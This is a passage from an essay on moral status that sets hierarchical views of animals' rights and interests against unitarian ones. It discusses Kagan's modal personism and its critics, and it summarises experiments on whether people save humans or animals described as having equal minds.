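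At the other extreme, animals might have no rights at all. Killoren and Streiffer (2022) quote a formula that Robert Nozick discussed in 1974: maximize the total happiness of all living beings, but place strict limits on what we may do to humans. We may then sacrifice an animal, but not a human, whenever others gain more than the victim loses. Nozick called this "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", and he didn't fully endorse it. Kagan considers a similar view, which he calls restricted deontology. (Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.) According to Elmore, Kagan rejects this view because animals will have, at least to some degree, whatever capacity gives people rights. Animals should then have rights too, but weaker ones.

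DeGrazia and Millum start close to Nozick, with "rights for persons, utilitarianism for sentient nonpersons" as a first approximation. But they think a sharp line between persons and nonpersons would be arbitrary, so they give partly self-aware animals weaker rights. This brings them closer to Kagan, though they still count equal pains equally.

The three accounts differ most clearly when the victims and the beneficiaries belong to the same species.

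| Account | Killing 10 people to save 100 people | Killing 10 pigs to save 100 pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Same rights for all | wrong | equally wrong |
| Weaker rights for animals | wrong | less wrong, perhaps permissible |
| Rights for persons only | wrong | permissible |

### Killing ten to save a hundred

In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2020), Caviola, Kahane and colleagues put choices like these to 4,662 people in ten studies. Most participants were Americans recruited online. In the first study, 905 people read that a virus would kill 100 individuals unless someone infected 10 healthy ones, who would otherwise have lived, to find a vaccine. Each participant read about one species and rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

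The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.35 for dogs and 4.85 for pigs. Caviola and colleagues also asked how many individuals the experiment would have to save to make killing the ten permissible. For humans, 65 percent of participants answered that no number would be enough, compared with 36 percent for dogs and 25 percent for pigs. Among those who named a number, the median was 100 for humans and 50 for pigs, so the threshold for pigs was lower but not far lower. The bigger difference is that most people named a number for pigs but not for humans.

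Another study asked 142 people about all four combinations of humans and pigs.

| Killing 10 to save 100 | Called it right | Called it wrong whatever the number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Humans to save humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Humans to save pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Pigs to save humans | 85.9% | 14.8% |
| Pigs to save pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |

When the victims were pigs, it made little difference whether the killing saved humans or other pigs. Four in five participants would kill pigs to save pigs, but only half would kill humans to save humans, and a lower status weight can't explain this difference. These answers are evidence about rights against harm, and they tell us almost nothing about whether a pig's pain counts for less. (The short descriptions in this study didn't make clear whether the ten would have died anyway, but the first study did.)

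People might accept killing some pigs to save more because they care less about harming pigs than humans, or because they care more about saving as many pigs as possible. To separate these motives, Caviola and colleagues gave 113 people two kinds of dilemma. In the first, harming a few would save more. In the second, the harm would outweigh any benefit to others, but the person causing it would gain something, such as money. Someone who objects to harm in both kinds is reluctant to harm, while someone who objects only in the second is judging harm by its results. Participants were much more reluctant to harm humans than pigs, but their concern for saving the greater number did not differ significantly between the two.

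The same pattern appeared when opposing the harm took time or money. At Oxford, 200 students read about a planned experiment that would cause pain, but no lasting damage, to 50 piglets or 50 human infants in order to help thousands of others of the same kind. When the subjects were infants, 38 percent of students spent time writing arguments for a campaign against the experiment, compared with 19 percent when the subjects were piglets. Students also gave the campaign more of their £3 payment when the subjects were infants, an average of 52 pence compared with 21. The students didn't know that the experiment and the campaign were fictitious.

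Caviola and colleagues conclude that weaker rights for animals fit people's judgments better than Nozick's formula does. If participants had applied only cost-benefit reasoning to pigs, nearly all should have approved of killing 10 to save 100, and the average rating should have been close to 7. But the ratings may not be good evidence that people think pigs have rights. In a further study, 155 of the 177 people who rated destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred also gave less than 7, and few of them can have thought that chairs have rights. A quarter of participants would not kill ten pigs no matter how many other pigs that would save, which is better evidence that some people think pigs have rights.

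### Is it the relationship that differs?

People may have stricter rules about killing humans because of how they are related to other humans. To test one version of this idea, Caviola and colleagues asked 301 people about killing one individual to save five. Participants imagined that all six were their own brothers, strangers from a distant country, their own dogs, or unfamiliar dogs. They felt far closer to their own dogs than to the strangers. Yet they rated killing one of their own dogs to save the other five at 4.22, compared with 3.04 for killing one stranger to save five. They rated killing one brother to save five at 3.32, which was not significantly different from the rating for strangers.

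This is weaker evidence against closeness than it looks. A man who loves all six of his brothers has a stronger reason not to kill one and a stronger reason to save the other five, and the two may cancel out. But loyalty to humanity should cancel out in the same way, because the person killed and the people saved are all human. If it does, it can't explain why we are more willing to kill a dog to save dogs than a human to save humans.

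Relationships can differ in more than closeness. A farmer owns the herd and has to look after all of it, so killing a few animals to save the rest may be part of the job. Nobody has such authority over other people. Participants largely agreed that it is acceptable to own a pig and rejected owning a human. They also rated killing pigs as more acceptable than killing dogs, though Caviola and colleagues regard the two species as similar in intelligence and emotional capacity. Perhaps people have different rules for animals they eat, animals they live with and each other, and none of these rules reflects a ranking of moral status.

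Ownership is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people made a similar distinction for zebras, which few of them would think of as property. Participants rated pushing a zebra off a footbridge to save five zebras at 3.95, and pushing a human to save five humans at 2.86. A better test, which the experiments didn't include, would involve an agent with no ties to anyone on Earth. Suppose a Martian surgeon could kill one human to save five humans, or one pig to save five pigs. If we think only killing the human would be wrong, the difference can't come from the surgeon's relationships. The most likely explanation would then be that humans have a stronger right not to be killed, which would support the hierarchical view's claim about rights.

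### When the animals have the greater capacities

Kagan bases stronger rights on richer psychological capacities, and DeGrazia and Millum base them on self-awareness. People's judgments respond to such capacities even when species stays the same. In one study, 625 people read about fictional extraterrestrials and rated killing those that lived by instinct about half a point more acceptable than killing those that had language and made plans. Whether the extraterrestrials could suffer did not affect the ratings.

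But capacities didn't explain the judgments about humans and animals. Caviola and colleagues asked 233 people about either chimpanzees or humans whose severe cognitive impairments made them less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Participants believed this description and thought both groups could suffer about equally. They were still less averse to harming the chimpanzees, rating killing 10 to save 100 at 4.43 for chimpanzees and 3.47 for humans.

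The last study described puppies with an extremely high capacity for happiness and pain, and patients in a persistent vegetative state who would never feel anything again. This time the 201 participants were *more* averse to harming the animals, yet they still thought it more acceptable to kill 10 puppies to save 100 than to kill 10 patients to save 100 (3.80 compared with 3.10). Their moral judgments must therefore depend on something besides their aversion to doing the harm.

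Some participants may not have accepted the description, since they rated the patients' suffering at 3.32 on average, on a scale where 1 meant none at all. The patients' past wishes may also have mattered. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum argue that a permanently unconscious man can still have an interest in how others treat him if he had wishes about it while he was conscious. Participants may have assumed that the patients would have refused to die for a vaccine, whereas a puppy never had any such wishes.

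## Do the intuitions follow mental capacity or membership of the human species?

Suppose the lifeboat holds a dog and a woman so cognitively impaired that she can understand and plan only about as much as the dog can. Each would lose 80 units of welfare by dying. Most people would presumably still save the woman, just as Caviola's participants were more protective of humans than of more intelligent chimpanzees.

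The unitarian compares 80 with 80. A hierarchy theorist who bases status on mental capacities must give the woman and the dog the same weight, say 0.3, and so compares 24 with 24. On either view, the rescuer has no reason to prefer one to the other.

A preference for humans over animals with similar minds would be a bigger problem for hierarchy theorists than for unitarians. Unitarians already think that many of our reactions to humans and animals are mistaken, whereas hierarchy theorists ask us to trust them. We would rather relieve a human's toothache than a mouse's, and hierarchy theorists infer that a richer mind gives the human's pain more weight. But if we also prefer the human when the two minds are alike, a richer mind can't be the reason for that preference, and it may not be the reason in the toothache case either.

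The same theory ranks the woman below other humans. Lloyd thinks many people would reject this, because they believe that killing a person with a severe impairment for her organs, to save several others like her, is just as wrong as killing a person without impairments to save several others without impairments.

Unitarians have a milder version of this problem. If people without impairments usually have more welfare to lose, unitarians should usually save them first. Lloyd answers that favoring whoever has more at stake is far less objectionable than giving someone's equal interests less weight. He adds that unitarians who aren't consequentialists can require a minimum difference in stakes before anyone gets priority. Suppose a toothache lowers welfare by 20 units for most humans, 14 for a person with a severe impairment, and 1 for a cockroach. If the minimum is 10, most humans get priority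 over the cockroach but not over the person with the impairment. If a toothache also lowers a dog's welfare by 14 units, most humans don't get priority over the dog either.

### Could she have been a person?

Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, answers that the woman, unlike the dog, could have been a person. By a person he means someone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A human who is not a person but could have been one is, in his terms, a modal person. He argues that most people accept "modal personism", the view that modal personhood raises an individual's status, but says he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

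Modal personhood comes in degrees, which depend on how different the world would have to be for the individual to be a person. If a car accident caused the woman's impairment, she would be a person today but for the accident. If a genetic condition caused it, a small change in her genes might have been enough to make her a person. Lloyd's dog Fido could have been a person only if scientists had developed a therapy that transforms dogs' minds, so he is a very weak modal person.

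Kagan writes in an overview of his book that modal personhood helps only "somewhat". It puts people with severe impairments above animals with similar minds, but not necessarily level with other people. Suppose it raises the woman's weight from 0.3 to 0.4, while the dog's stays at 0.3. If each would lose 80 units, her loss counts as 32 and the dog's as 24, so we should save her. But if the dog had 110 units to lose, its loss would count as 33 and we should save the dog. Anyone who would still save the woman needs a larger adjustment or another explanation.

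### Why would it matter what she could have been?

The *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published Kagan's 2016 article with replies by DeGrazia, McMahan and Singer. DeGrazia's *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* (2016) considers Kagan's suggestion that it can be rational to regret the loss of a good more if we nearly had it. A football fan is more upset when the kicker's final attempt bounces off the upright than when it misses widely, but the near miss still scores no points. Similarly, we may regret that an accident prevented someone from becoming a person, but our regret doesn't explain why the fact that she could have become one should affect her moral status.

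DeGrazia also applies the same reasoning to sentience. Suppose an injury before birth prevents a mouse from ever becoming conscious. The reasoning implies that this mouse has moral standing, just as a sentient mouse does, because it could have been sentient. DeGrazia finds this strange, since the mouse has no experiences that could matter.

Lloyd thinks the most promising defense of Kagan appeals to luck. It seems wrong that an accident or a genetic mutation could take away most of someone's moral status. But Lloyd doubts that narrowly missing out on something is worse luck, in any sense that matters morally, than never having come close to it. He compares two poor children, one whose parents lost a fortune just before the child was born and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but nobody thinks this gives the child a stronger claim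 to help.

Lloyd suspects that near misses seem worse because of how they make people feel. If Bill Gates hands out $100 bills at an office while one employee is out buying coffee, she will probably be annoyed. But if she is too stoical to mind, he thinks she is no worse off than if Gates had never come.

Good luck is also a problem for the appeal to luck. Lloyd imagines Romulus, a dog born with a human's mental capacities because of a genetic fluke. Kagan would give Romulus a person's status, since he thinks that, of the capacities an individual could have had, only greater ones affect its status. Lloyd agrees about Romulus, but asks why good luck can raise an individual's status so much if bad luck can't lower it.

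### Who could have been a person?

Even if modal personhood matters, it may not apply to everyone Kagan wants to protect. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, describes two women with the same severe impairment. Grace's came from a developmental accident when she was an embryo, and Jane's is genetic. If nobody could have existed with different genes, only Grace could have been a person. Kagan reported in 2016 that, in such a case, Jane's interests seemed to him to matter much less. None of the people Jaquet asked had this reaction. According to Lloyd, Kagan is now inclined to think that people could have had different genes, which would let him protect Jane too.

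In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan argues that the category is smaller still. He thinks each of us is essentially an embodied mind, a being with the capacity for consciousness, so nothing that lacks this capacity could have been one of us. In most people with severe impairments, he believes, the brain lost what it needed for personhood before consciousness developed, so the conscious individual never had a chance of becoming a person. McMahan acknowledges that this account of identity is controversial.

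McMahan has another objection that doesn't depend on it. Kagan's 2016 definition leaves out anyone who can still become a person, such as a healthy newborn. But it includes an infant born without cerebral hemispheres, who will never be conscious, because that infant could have been a person. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that this infant has a higher status than the newborn. If Kagan broadens the definition to include potential persons, a fetus late in pregnancy will count as close to being a person, perhaps closer than an adult with a severe impairment. The fetus's interests might then matter more than the adult's comparable interests, a conclusion McMahan expects most people to reject.

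Animals could also become modal persons. McMahan and DeGrazia imagine a genetic treatment that gradually gives a dog the mind of a person. Once it exists, every ordinary dog could have been a person, so DeGrazia concludes that dogs would outrank any humans whose genes ruled out personhood. Jaquet imagines that scientists in 2040 have tested such a treatment on fish and then reserved it for humans. He thinks people would obviously keep treating fish as they do now.

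Kagan can reply that modal personhood would still be weak in most of these animals. This reply fails if the treatment is so common that an animal misses it only by chance. In Lloyd's example, nearly all dogs receive a therapy that makes them more intelligent, but Rover misses out because of a mix-up at the vet's. Rover could easily have been more intelligent, so Kagan's view implies that his status is higher than if nobody had invented the therapy, even though his mind would be the same either way.

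Singer treats Kagan's proposal as an old idea, the view that someone's interests count more if she belongs to a species whose typical adults are persons. Natural law ethicists, who derive moral rules from human nature, commonly defend this view. BioEdge quotes Singer's remark that they use it to oppose abortion and euthanasia for people with profound intellectual disabilities. However, if Jane's genes meant that she could never have been a person, natural law would still give her full status as a member of a species of persons, whereas Kagan's 2016 view might not. But Singer is right that Kagan's proposal faces many of the same objections as the natural law view.

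### Lloyd's dilemma

Lloyd concludes from these problems that if a hierarchy theorist bases status on what individuals can actually do, some humans will rank about as low as animals. The theorist can avoid this only by basing status on something else, such as what an individual could have done or what other members of the species can do, but Lloyd thinks it is hard to see why that should matter so much.

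Basing status on species also has odd results. Lloyd imagines that gene editing divides humanity into A-humans and B-humans, who can't have fertile offspring together but are otherwise unchanged. By coincidence, the whole next generation of A-humans is born with a severe cognitive impairment, as are a few B-humans. If status depends on what is typical for a species, these A-humans have a lower status than B-humans with the same impairment. Kagan's view avoids this result, since all of them could have been persons.

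McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) accepts the first of Lloyd's alternatives. According to Lloyd, McMahan bases the right not to be killed on actual capacities and is willing to give up the intuition that people with severe impairments have the same right as others. Unitarians avoid the choice because they require only sentience or simple agency for full status. Their view excludes infants who are born without a cerebrum and can never be conscious, but Lloyd thinks fewer people would object to that than to giving the woman in the lifeboat a lower status.

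### Differences among ordinary adults

Our intuitions don't seem to follow mental capacity among ordinary adults either. If two strangers with equally good lives ahead of them are drowning, hardly anyone would decide whom to save by who reasons better. This is Kagan's problem of normal variation, and he solves it by proposing only a few levels of status, with all ordinary adults on the same one.

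He considers a simpler solution, on which status rises with mental capacity throughout the animal kingdom and levels off only once capacity reaches the ordinary human range. He rejects it because he can't see why small differences in capacity should matter everywhere except within that range.

Lloyd points out that having only a few levels of moral status doesn't help the woman in the lifeboat, because her capacities differ greatly from those of most adults. But Kagan's practical realism about moral rules might raise her status. We may be so bad at telling who falls just short of being a person that the best rules would put all but the most extreme cases on the same level as everyone else. Or perhaps people can't bring themselves to treat humans with severe impairments no better than animals with similar minds, so rules requiring this would be useless. Kagan leaves these questions open because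 they depend on facts he isn't confident about.

The appeal to motivation would protect the woman, but only because other people care about her. By the same reasoning, dogs might deserve a higher status than pigs if people couldn't bring themselves to treat the two alike, even though Kagan thinks their capacities may be on the same level.

### Are people really speciesists?

If most people would save the woman rather than the dog, they seem to favor humans as such. Timmerman (2018) denies this in *You're Probably Not Really A Speciesist*. He agrees that people will say humans matter more than animals, but thinks this claim conflicts with their deeper beliefs and that they would give it up once they noticed the conflict.

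Jaquet discusses the two cases Timmerman relies on. Anomaly has human parents and looks like any other baby, but a mutation means she could never have children with a human. Irene is a woman who looks like a dog after a mad scientist gives her a chemical, though her DNA remains human. Both have mental capacities like a dog's. Anomaly isn't human if species depends on genes, and Irene isn't human if it depends on observable traits. So on either definition, ranking all humans above all other beings implies that one of them has a lower status than the other, which Timmerman expects people to find absurd.

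Jaquet agrees that Anomaly and Irene matter as much as anyone else. But he predicts that most people would insist that both are human, and that the scientific definitions don't capture what they mean by "human". He adds that someone who gives up a belief after learning what it implies still held it before. He also argues that speciesists needn't have any beliefs about moral status, just as a man who treats Black people with contempt is a racist even if he has never thought about their moral status.

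Timmerman's cases wouldn't support a hierarchy based on mental capacities even if he were right. Anomaly and Irene have no greater capacities than a dog, so anyone who thinks they matter as much as other people must be responding to something else, perhaps that the two were born to human parents.

Kagan has a different argument that people aren't speciesists, using nonhuman characters who do have human-like minds. He doubts that people think pain counts for less when it is felt by Superman or the alien in the film *ET*. These reactions fit a hierarchy based on capacities, although viewers' fondness for both characters may also contribute to them. Jaquet replies that someone who looks down on Black people but not on Asian people is still a racist, so people could be speciesists about pigs but not about Superman. He also cites an experiment in which more than half of the participants would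 save a human rather than an equally intelligent alien.

People may also care about minds and use species as a quick way to judge them. Stijn Bruers argues this because people who favor humans usually point to humans' mental abilities when asked why, though he still regards such people as speciesists. To test the idea, Jaquet imagines glasses that make persons glow and identify them more reliably than species does. If people used species only to identify persons, they would switch to the glasses and start treating humans who don't glow as they now treat animals. Jaquet doesn't believe they would. He thinks people favor humans first and mention intelligence afterwards because it sounds like a better reason.

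Bruers could answer that people often keep following a rule of thumb where it no longer serves its purpose. The hierarchy theorist could then explain our preference for the woman in the lifeboat as a useful habit misapplied. But a habit of using species to judge minds wouldn't explain why people prefer a human to an alien whom the experimenters describe as equally intelligent.

### What can a hierarchy theorist take from the lifeboat?

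The humans and the dog in the original lifeboat differ in both species and mental capacity. Even if we make the stakes equal, we can't tell from this case which difference produces our preference for the humans. We can estimate how much each contributes by considering the case of the woman with the impairment.

Suppose someone would spare most humans one unit of pain unless a dog would otherwise suffer more than 10. That choice alone might suggest that they give dogs a status weight of 0.1. But suppose they would also spare one unit of pain for a woman with the same mental capacities as the dog, unless the dog would suffer more than 8. Capacities can't explain why her pain counts 8 times as much as the dog's. If the effects of species and capacities multiply, capacities account for only the remaining factor of 10/8, or 1.25, so the dog's weight based on capacities alone is 0.8. Someone who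 protects both humans equally would give the figure 10 each time, and their choices would provide no evidence that capacities matter.

Kagan could attribute some of the factor of 8 to modal personhood. He would then have to give the same advantage to a dog that came equally close to being a person, which few people seem to find intuitive. Another option is to base status on being human. Jaquet objects in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* that species membership is a merely biological property, like skin color, and that such properties can't affect how much equal interests count. A hierarchy based on rationality or self-awareness avoids this objection but doesn't explain why we should save the woman.

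Hierarchy theorists can also dismiss the preference for the woman as a mistake, as McMahan is willing to do with the intuition about killing. They can still appeal to Kagan's general argument that beings with more of what gives them standing should count for more, since that argument doesn't rely on lifeboat cases. But if they reject our preference for the woman while relying on our preference for other humans, they have to explain why we should trust only the second preference.

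The poetry-writing retriever would provide better evidence. Suppose someone would flip a coin between this retriever and an ordinary human, but would save the retriever over an ordinary dog with just as much to lose. Both animals are dogs, so she must be responding to the difference between their minds. A hierarchy theorist could use this judgment even if the same person would save the woman with the impairment over an ordinary dog, as long as the theorist admits that capacity doesn't explain the choice to save the woman.

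## What do people choose when the human and the animal are described as equal?

Psychologists have run experiments much like the choice between the two retrievers, usually with chimpanzees or monkeys instead of dogs. They tell participants how clever each animal is and then ask whom to save. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with a total of 2,217 Americans recruited online. In three of them, participants said whom they themselves should help. In the others, the researchers changed who does the rescuing or asked about causing harm.

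### One dose of medicine

In the first study, 250 people read about scientists who were studying how chimpanzees and humans with mental impairments solve puzzles. Some of the humans and chimpanzees had lower mental capacities. They communicated only in rudimentary ways, had no self-awareness, acted mostly on impulse and couldn't plan ahead. Others had higher capacities. They had some language and self-awareness and a basic sense of right and wrong, and they could make simple plans. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee on the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all of them could feel pain and suffering equally.

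Participants then imagined that two of these individuals had caught a fatal disease and there was only enough medicine for one. They said which one they should ethically save, or that either choice would be equally right.

| Mental capacities | Saved the human | Either equally right | Saved the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human higher, chimpanzee lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
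| Both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human lower, chimpanzee higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, more than three-quarters of participants chose to save the human. About one in five called the two choices equally right, which is the answer we would expect from someone who based moral status only on individual mental capacities and thought that both had the same amount to lose. Even when the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, two-thirds chose to save the human.

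Capacities did make some difference. The share who saved the human fell from 85.6 to 66.0 percent as the comparison shifted in the chimpanzee's favor. The effect is clearer when both individuals belong to the same species. Given a choice between two chimpanzees, 48.0 percent saved the one with higher capacities, 0.8 percent saved the other, and the rest thought the two choices were equally right.

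People may have this preference because a chimpanzee that makes plans and forms complex relationships has more to lose by dying. Loyalty to humans can't explain the preference.

When the choice was between two humans with the same gap in capacities, 67.2 percent of participants thought it equally right to save either one, and only 32.4 percent favored the one with higher capacities. This is a problem for both sides, because if such a gap affects an individual's status, or how much that individual loses by dying, it should do so in humans as well as in chimpanzees.

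Some participants did not accept that the minds were equal. Before choosing, participants rated the mental capacities of each kind of being from 0 to 100. Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people, about one in seven of those recruited, who rated the chimpanzees at least 5 points below humans at the same mental level, even though they had just read that the two were exactly the same. The researchers kept people who doubted that chimpanzees could suffer as much as humans, but the pattern was the same when they repeated the analysis without these people.

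### Chimpanzees with extraordinary minds

The humans in that study all had impairments, and even the cleverest chimpanzees had far less mental ability than an ordinary person. In the second study, the researchers told 253 people about work on enhancing human minds and raised the possibility that scientists might enhance chimpanzees too. Each human or chimpanzee they described had the mind of an animal, the mind of an ordinary human, or a mind far better than any human's.

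When the human and the chimpanzee had equal minds, 70.0 percent of participants favored the human, 26.9 percent thought either choice equally right, and 3.1 percent favored the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, 53.3 percent still favored the human, 17.8 percent were neutral and 28.9 percent favored the chimpanzee. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly says that the 53.3 percent chose the chimpanzee.)

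About a quarter of participants switched to the chimpanzee when its mind was described as better than the human's. For them, a large enough difference in mental capacity outweighed species. This gives Kagan's view some support, but limited support, because only a minority switched.

The 53.3 percent figure also combines three choices. In one, the chimpanzee was extraordinary and the human ordinary. In the other two, the human had only an animal's mental capacities. We can't tell from the combined figure how many people would let an ordinary human die to save an extraordinary chimpanzee.

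### Impaired aliens and gifted aliens

People may judge individuals by what is normal for their species, as natural law ethicists do. They might then save an impaired human over an equally intelligent chimpanzee because humans typically have better minds. Caviola and colleagues tested this explanation on 559 people, using an invented extraterrestrial species called Atlans.

Some participants read that typical Atlans think, talk and engage in politics as humans do, but that a few have severe mental disabilities and minds like a monkey's. Others read that typical Atlans have minds like a monkey's, but that a few are as clever as humans. The rest read about monkeys, a few of which were as clever as humans. An Atlan with a monkey-like mind was therefore disabled in the first version and typical in the second. If people judge individuals by what is typical of their species, they should give more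 help to the disabled Atlan, who belongs to a species of persons.

| Set against a human | Helped the human | Flipped a coin | Helped the nonhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlan from a typically clever species | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Atlan from a typically basic species | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

Each row averages four choices. The human's mind was better than the nonhuman's in one, worse in one and equal in two. How clever Atlans typically were made no significant difference. The small difference observed was in the direction the natural law view predicts, and with fewer than 200 people in each group, the study can't rule out a real difference of 10 or even 15 percentage points. But if that view explained most of the preference for humans, the preference should have nearly disappeared when the Atlan came from a clever species. Instead, more than half of participants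 still helped the human.

How clever the individual was mattered more. When participants chose between a clever Atlan and a human with a basic mind, the average answer was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, "flip a coin". They still clearly favored the same human over a clever monkey.

The gap between monkeys and Atlans is hard to explain. Typical monkeys and typically basic Atlans had similar minds, and neither is human, yet participants were 25 percentage points more likely to favor the human over the monkey than over the Atlan. Mental capacity and being human therefore can't be the only influences on their answers. People may find it easier to imagine a clever alien than a clever monkey, since clever aliens are common in films. The researchers asked participants only about the typical member of each species, so they don't know how clever participants thought each individual was.

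Participants in this study also read different wording, which said that we sometimes have to choose whose life to save, whose illness to treat and whose pain to relieve, and then asked whom they should help. Because one question covered all three choices, participants could not say that they would save the human's life but flip a coin over who gets a painkiller.

### Two sinking boats and magical snow

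In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used a story that children could follow. Long ago, magical snow fell on people and monkeys and made some of them much smarter and others much less smart. Their descendants inherited the change. Only the smart ones can speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future. A smart person and a smart monkey are exactly equally smart, and so are a less smart person and a less smart monkey. They can all feel emotions and physical pain equally and survive on their own.

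In the story, two boats are sinking, nobody aboard can swim, and the participant can save only one boat. The participants were 64 adults and 58 children in the United States and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were between 6 and 10 years old. Everyone answered four questions about the story, and the researchers excluded anyone who answered the same question wrong twice.

The researchers scored saving the person as −1, saving the monkey as 1 and "can't decide" as 0. An average of −0.62 means the share of participants who saved the person was 62 percentage points larger than the share who saved the monkey. The table shows this difference in percentage points, which is negative when more participants saved the monkey.

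| Choice | US adults | Spanish adults | US children | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | 77 | 71 | −12 | 27 |
| Smart person or smart monkey | 62 | 60 | 14 | 18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | 58 | 56 | −3 | 22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | 16 | 16 | −5 | −19 |
| Smart person or "super smart" monkey | 20 | 9 | −41 | −45 |

Adults in both countries strongly favored the person when the two were equally smart. In the United States, when both were smart, the average and spread of the answers imply that about two-thirds of adults saved the person, 3 percent saved the monkey and the rest couldn't decide.

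The super smart monkey was cleverer than any person. Adults were nearly evenly split between it and a smart person, and between a smart monkey and a less smart person. With samples of this size, the person's small leads in both comparisons could be due to chance. Children preferred the super smart monkey by more than 40 points.

Adults also preferred smart monkeys to less smart ones. Psychologists often measure the size of a preference by dividing the average answer by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. For the American adults this gives 0.52/0.62, or 0.84, which is a large effect by convention. Their preference for smart people over less smart people was also 0.84. In *Humans first*, capacity seemed to matter more among chimpanzees than among humans, but Caviola and colleagues found no clear sign of that here.

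### One clever monkey or five ordinary ones

In Spain, participants also chose between one individual and five. These choices measure how much extra weight people give to a better mind, regardless of whether they think it raises moral status or makes death a greater loss.

Spanish adults favored saving five less smart monkeys over one smart monkey by 48 points, so most of them did not think the smart monkey's life mattered more than the lives of five others. This is surprising if the usual unitarian explanation of the lifeboat is right. If a human loses 25 times as much as a dog by dying, because humans have plans, conversation and deep relationships, then a monkey that can talk and plan should also lose much more than one that can't. A hierarchy theorist who multiplies this larger loss by a higher status weight should be even more willing to save the smart monkey.

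When a smart person replaced the smart monkey, Spanish adults favored the person over the five less smart monkeys by 15 points. The smart monkey had trailed the same five monkeys by 48 points, although its mind was described as equal to the person's. Species seems to account for most of the 63-point difference, but some participants may have assumed that a person would live longer than a monkey.

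| One individual | Five individuals | Lead for the one, Spanish adults |
|---|---|---|
| Smart monkey | Less smart monkeys | −48 |
| Smart person | Less smart people | −53 |
| Smart person | Less smart monkeys | 15 |
| Smart person | Smart monkeys | −16 |
| Less smart person | Less smart monkeys | −1 |

The last two rows suggest that these adults, as a group, would trade one person for roughly five monkeys with the same mental capacities. Children leaned further than adults toward the five monkeys in each choice between a person and monkeys, but these differences were not statistically significant. Caviola and colleagues warn that the results are hard to interpret because species, capacity and numbers vary at once and may affect each other.

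### A hundred dogs

Americans gave very different answers about dogs. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021) asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults about sinking boats that carried different numbers of humans, dogs and pigs. These were ordinary people and animals, with no magical snow.

When the choice was between one human and one dog, 85 percent of adults saved the human and 8 percent saved the dog. Among children, 35 percent saved the human, 28 percent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. More people in both groups saved the human when the alternative was one pig (93 percent of adults and 57 percent of children).

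Most children chose to save ten dogs over one human, and 71 percent chose to save a hundred dogs over one human. Among adults, 61 percent chose to save one human over a hundred dogs. The paper's summary says that "almost all adults" would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, which exaggerates the result for dogs. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) later found that Polish children also favor humans less than Polish adults do.

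The children were doing more than choosing the larger number. Wilks and her colleagues included choices such as saving one human or ten plates, and the results were similar when they left out children who saved the plates. The children's choices also reflected more than which animals they liked. In a second experiment, 61 children and 64 adults said whom "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save, and their answers followed much the same pattern.

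Children and adults both rated humans as more intelligent than dogs and dogs as more intelligent than pigs. The two groups saw gaps of similar size, and they gave similar ratings for how much each species can suffer. People who saw a larger gap in intelligence tended to favor humans more, but since children and adults saw about the same gap, that gap can't explain why adults were so much more willing to let the dogs drown.

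Neither the children's nor the adults' answers fit the unitarian calculation well. On the invented figures of 2,000 units for a human's death and 80 for a dog's, a unitarian who adds up losses would save the human over one dog but save a hundred dogs over the human. Children agree with the unitarian about the hundred dogs, but many seem to count one dog's life as equal to one human's. Most adults agree with the unitarian about the single dog but not about the hundred. On the same figures, a hierarchy theorist could agree with the adults by giving dogs a status weight below 0.25. The adults might also refuse to add up the dogs' losses, as Regan does, or think that a human loses more than a hundred times as much as a dog.

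American adults put one human above a hundred dogs, while Spanish adults were almost evenly divided between one person and five monkeys. This may be because the Spanish participants answered in person, in parks and at a school, rather than online like the Americans, or because they had just heard a story in which monkeys could be as clever as people. Neither result shows how many animals people think are worth one human.

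### Nineteen animals in order

Most of these experiments offer only two boats or two patients at a time. In *How children and adults value different animal lives*, Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza (2021) instead asked 241 children aged 6 to 10 and 152 adults to rank which animals they would save with a limited supply of medicine. Piazza reports in *Is speciesism inevitable?* that the list had 19 animals, including a human.

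Participants also rated each animal's intelligence, capacity for pain, attractiveness, dangerousness and similarity to humans. They said whether people anywhere eat it and how tasty its meat would be. The researchers then checked which of these answers correlated with a high place in the queue for medicine.

At every age, people tended to save animals they found attractive, intelligent and similar to humans. Younger children gave more weight than adults to an animal's looks and gentle temperament, and less to its intelligence. Adults and older children were also more inclined to save animals that provide food for humans.

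The result about food is a reason for caution about all rescue experiments. Someone who saves a cow before a fox because people can eat the cow is treating the cow as more useful, not as mattering more in its own right. People might also save a human first partly because of what that human can do for others.

The ratings can't separate intelligence from similarity to humans as cleanly as the magical snow does, because people often consider the same animals the most intelligent and the most like us. An adult who saves a chimpanzee early may be responding to its intelligence or to its humanlike face.

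Young children's beliefs about pain were also unreliable. According to Piazza, they tended to think large animals such as elephants feel less pain than small ones such as worms. This is another reason to tell participants how much each animal can feel, as in the chimpanzee and magical snow experiments, rather than rely on what they already believe.

### How many animals' suffering equals one human's?

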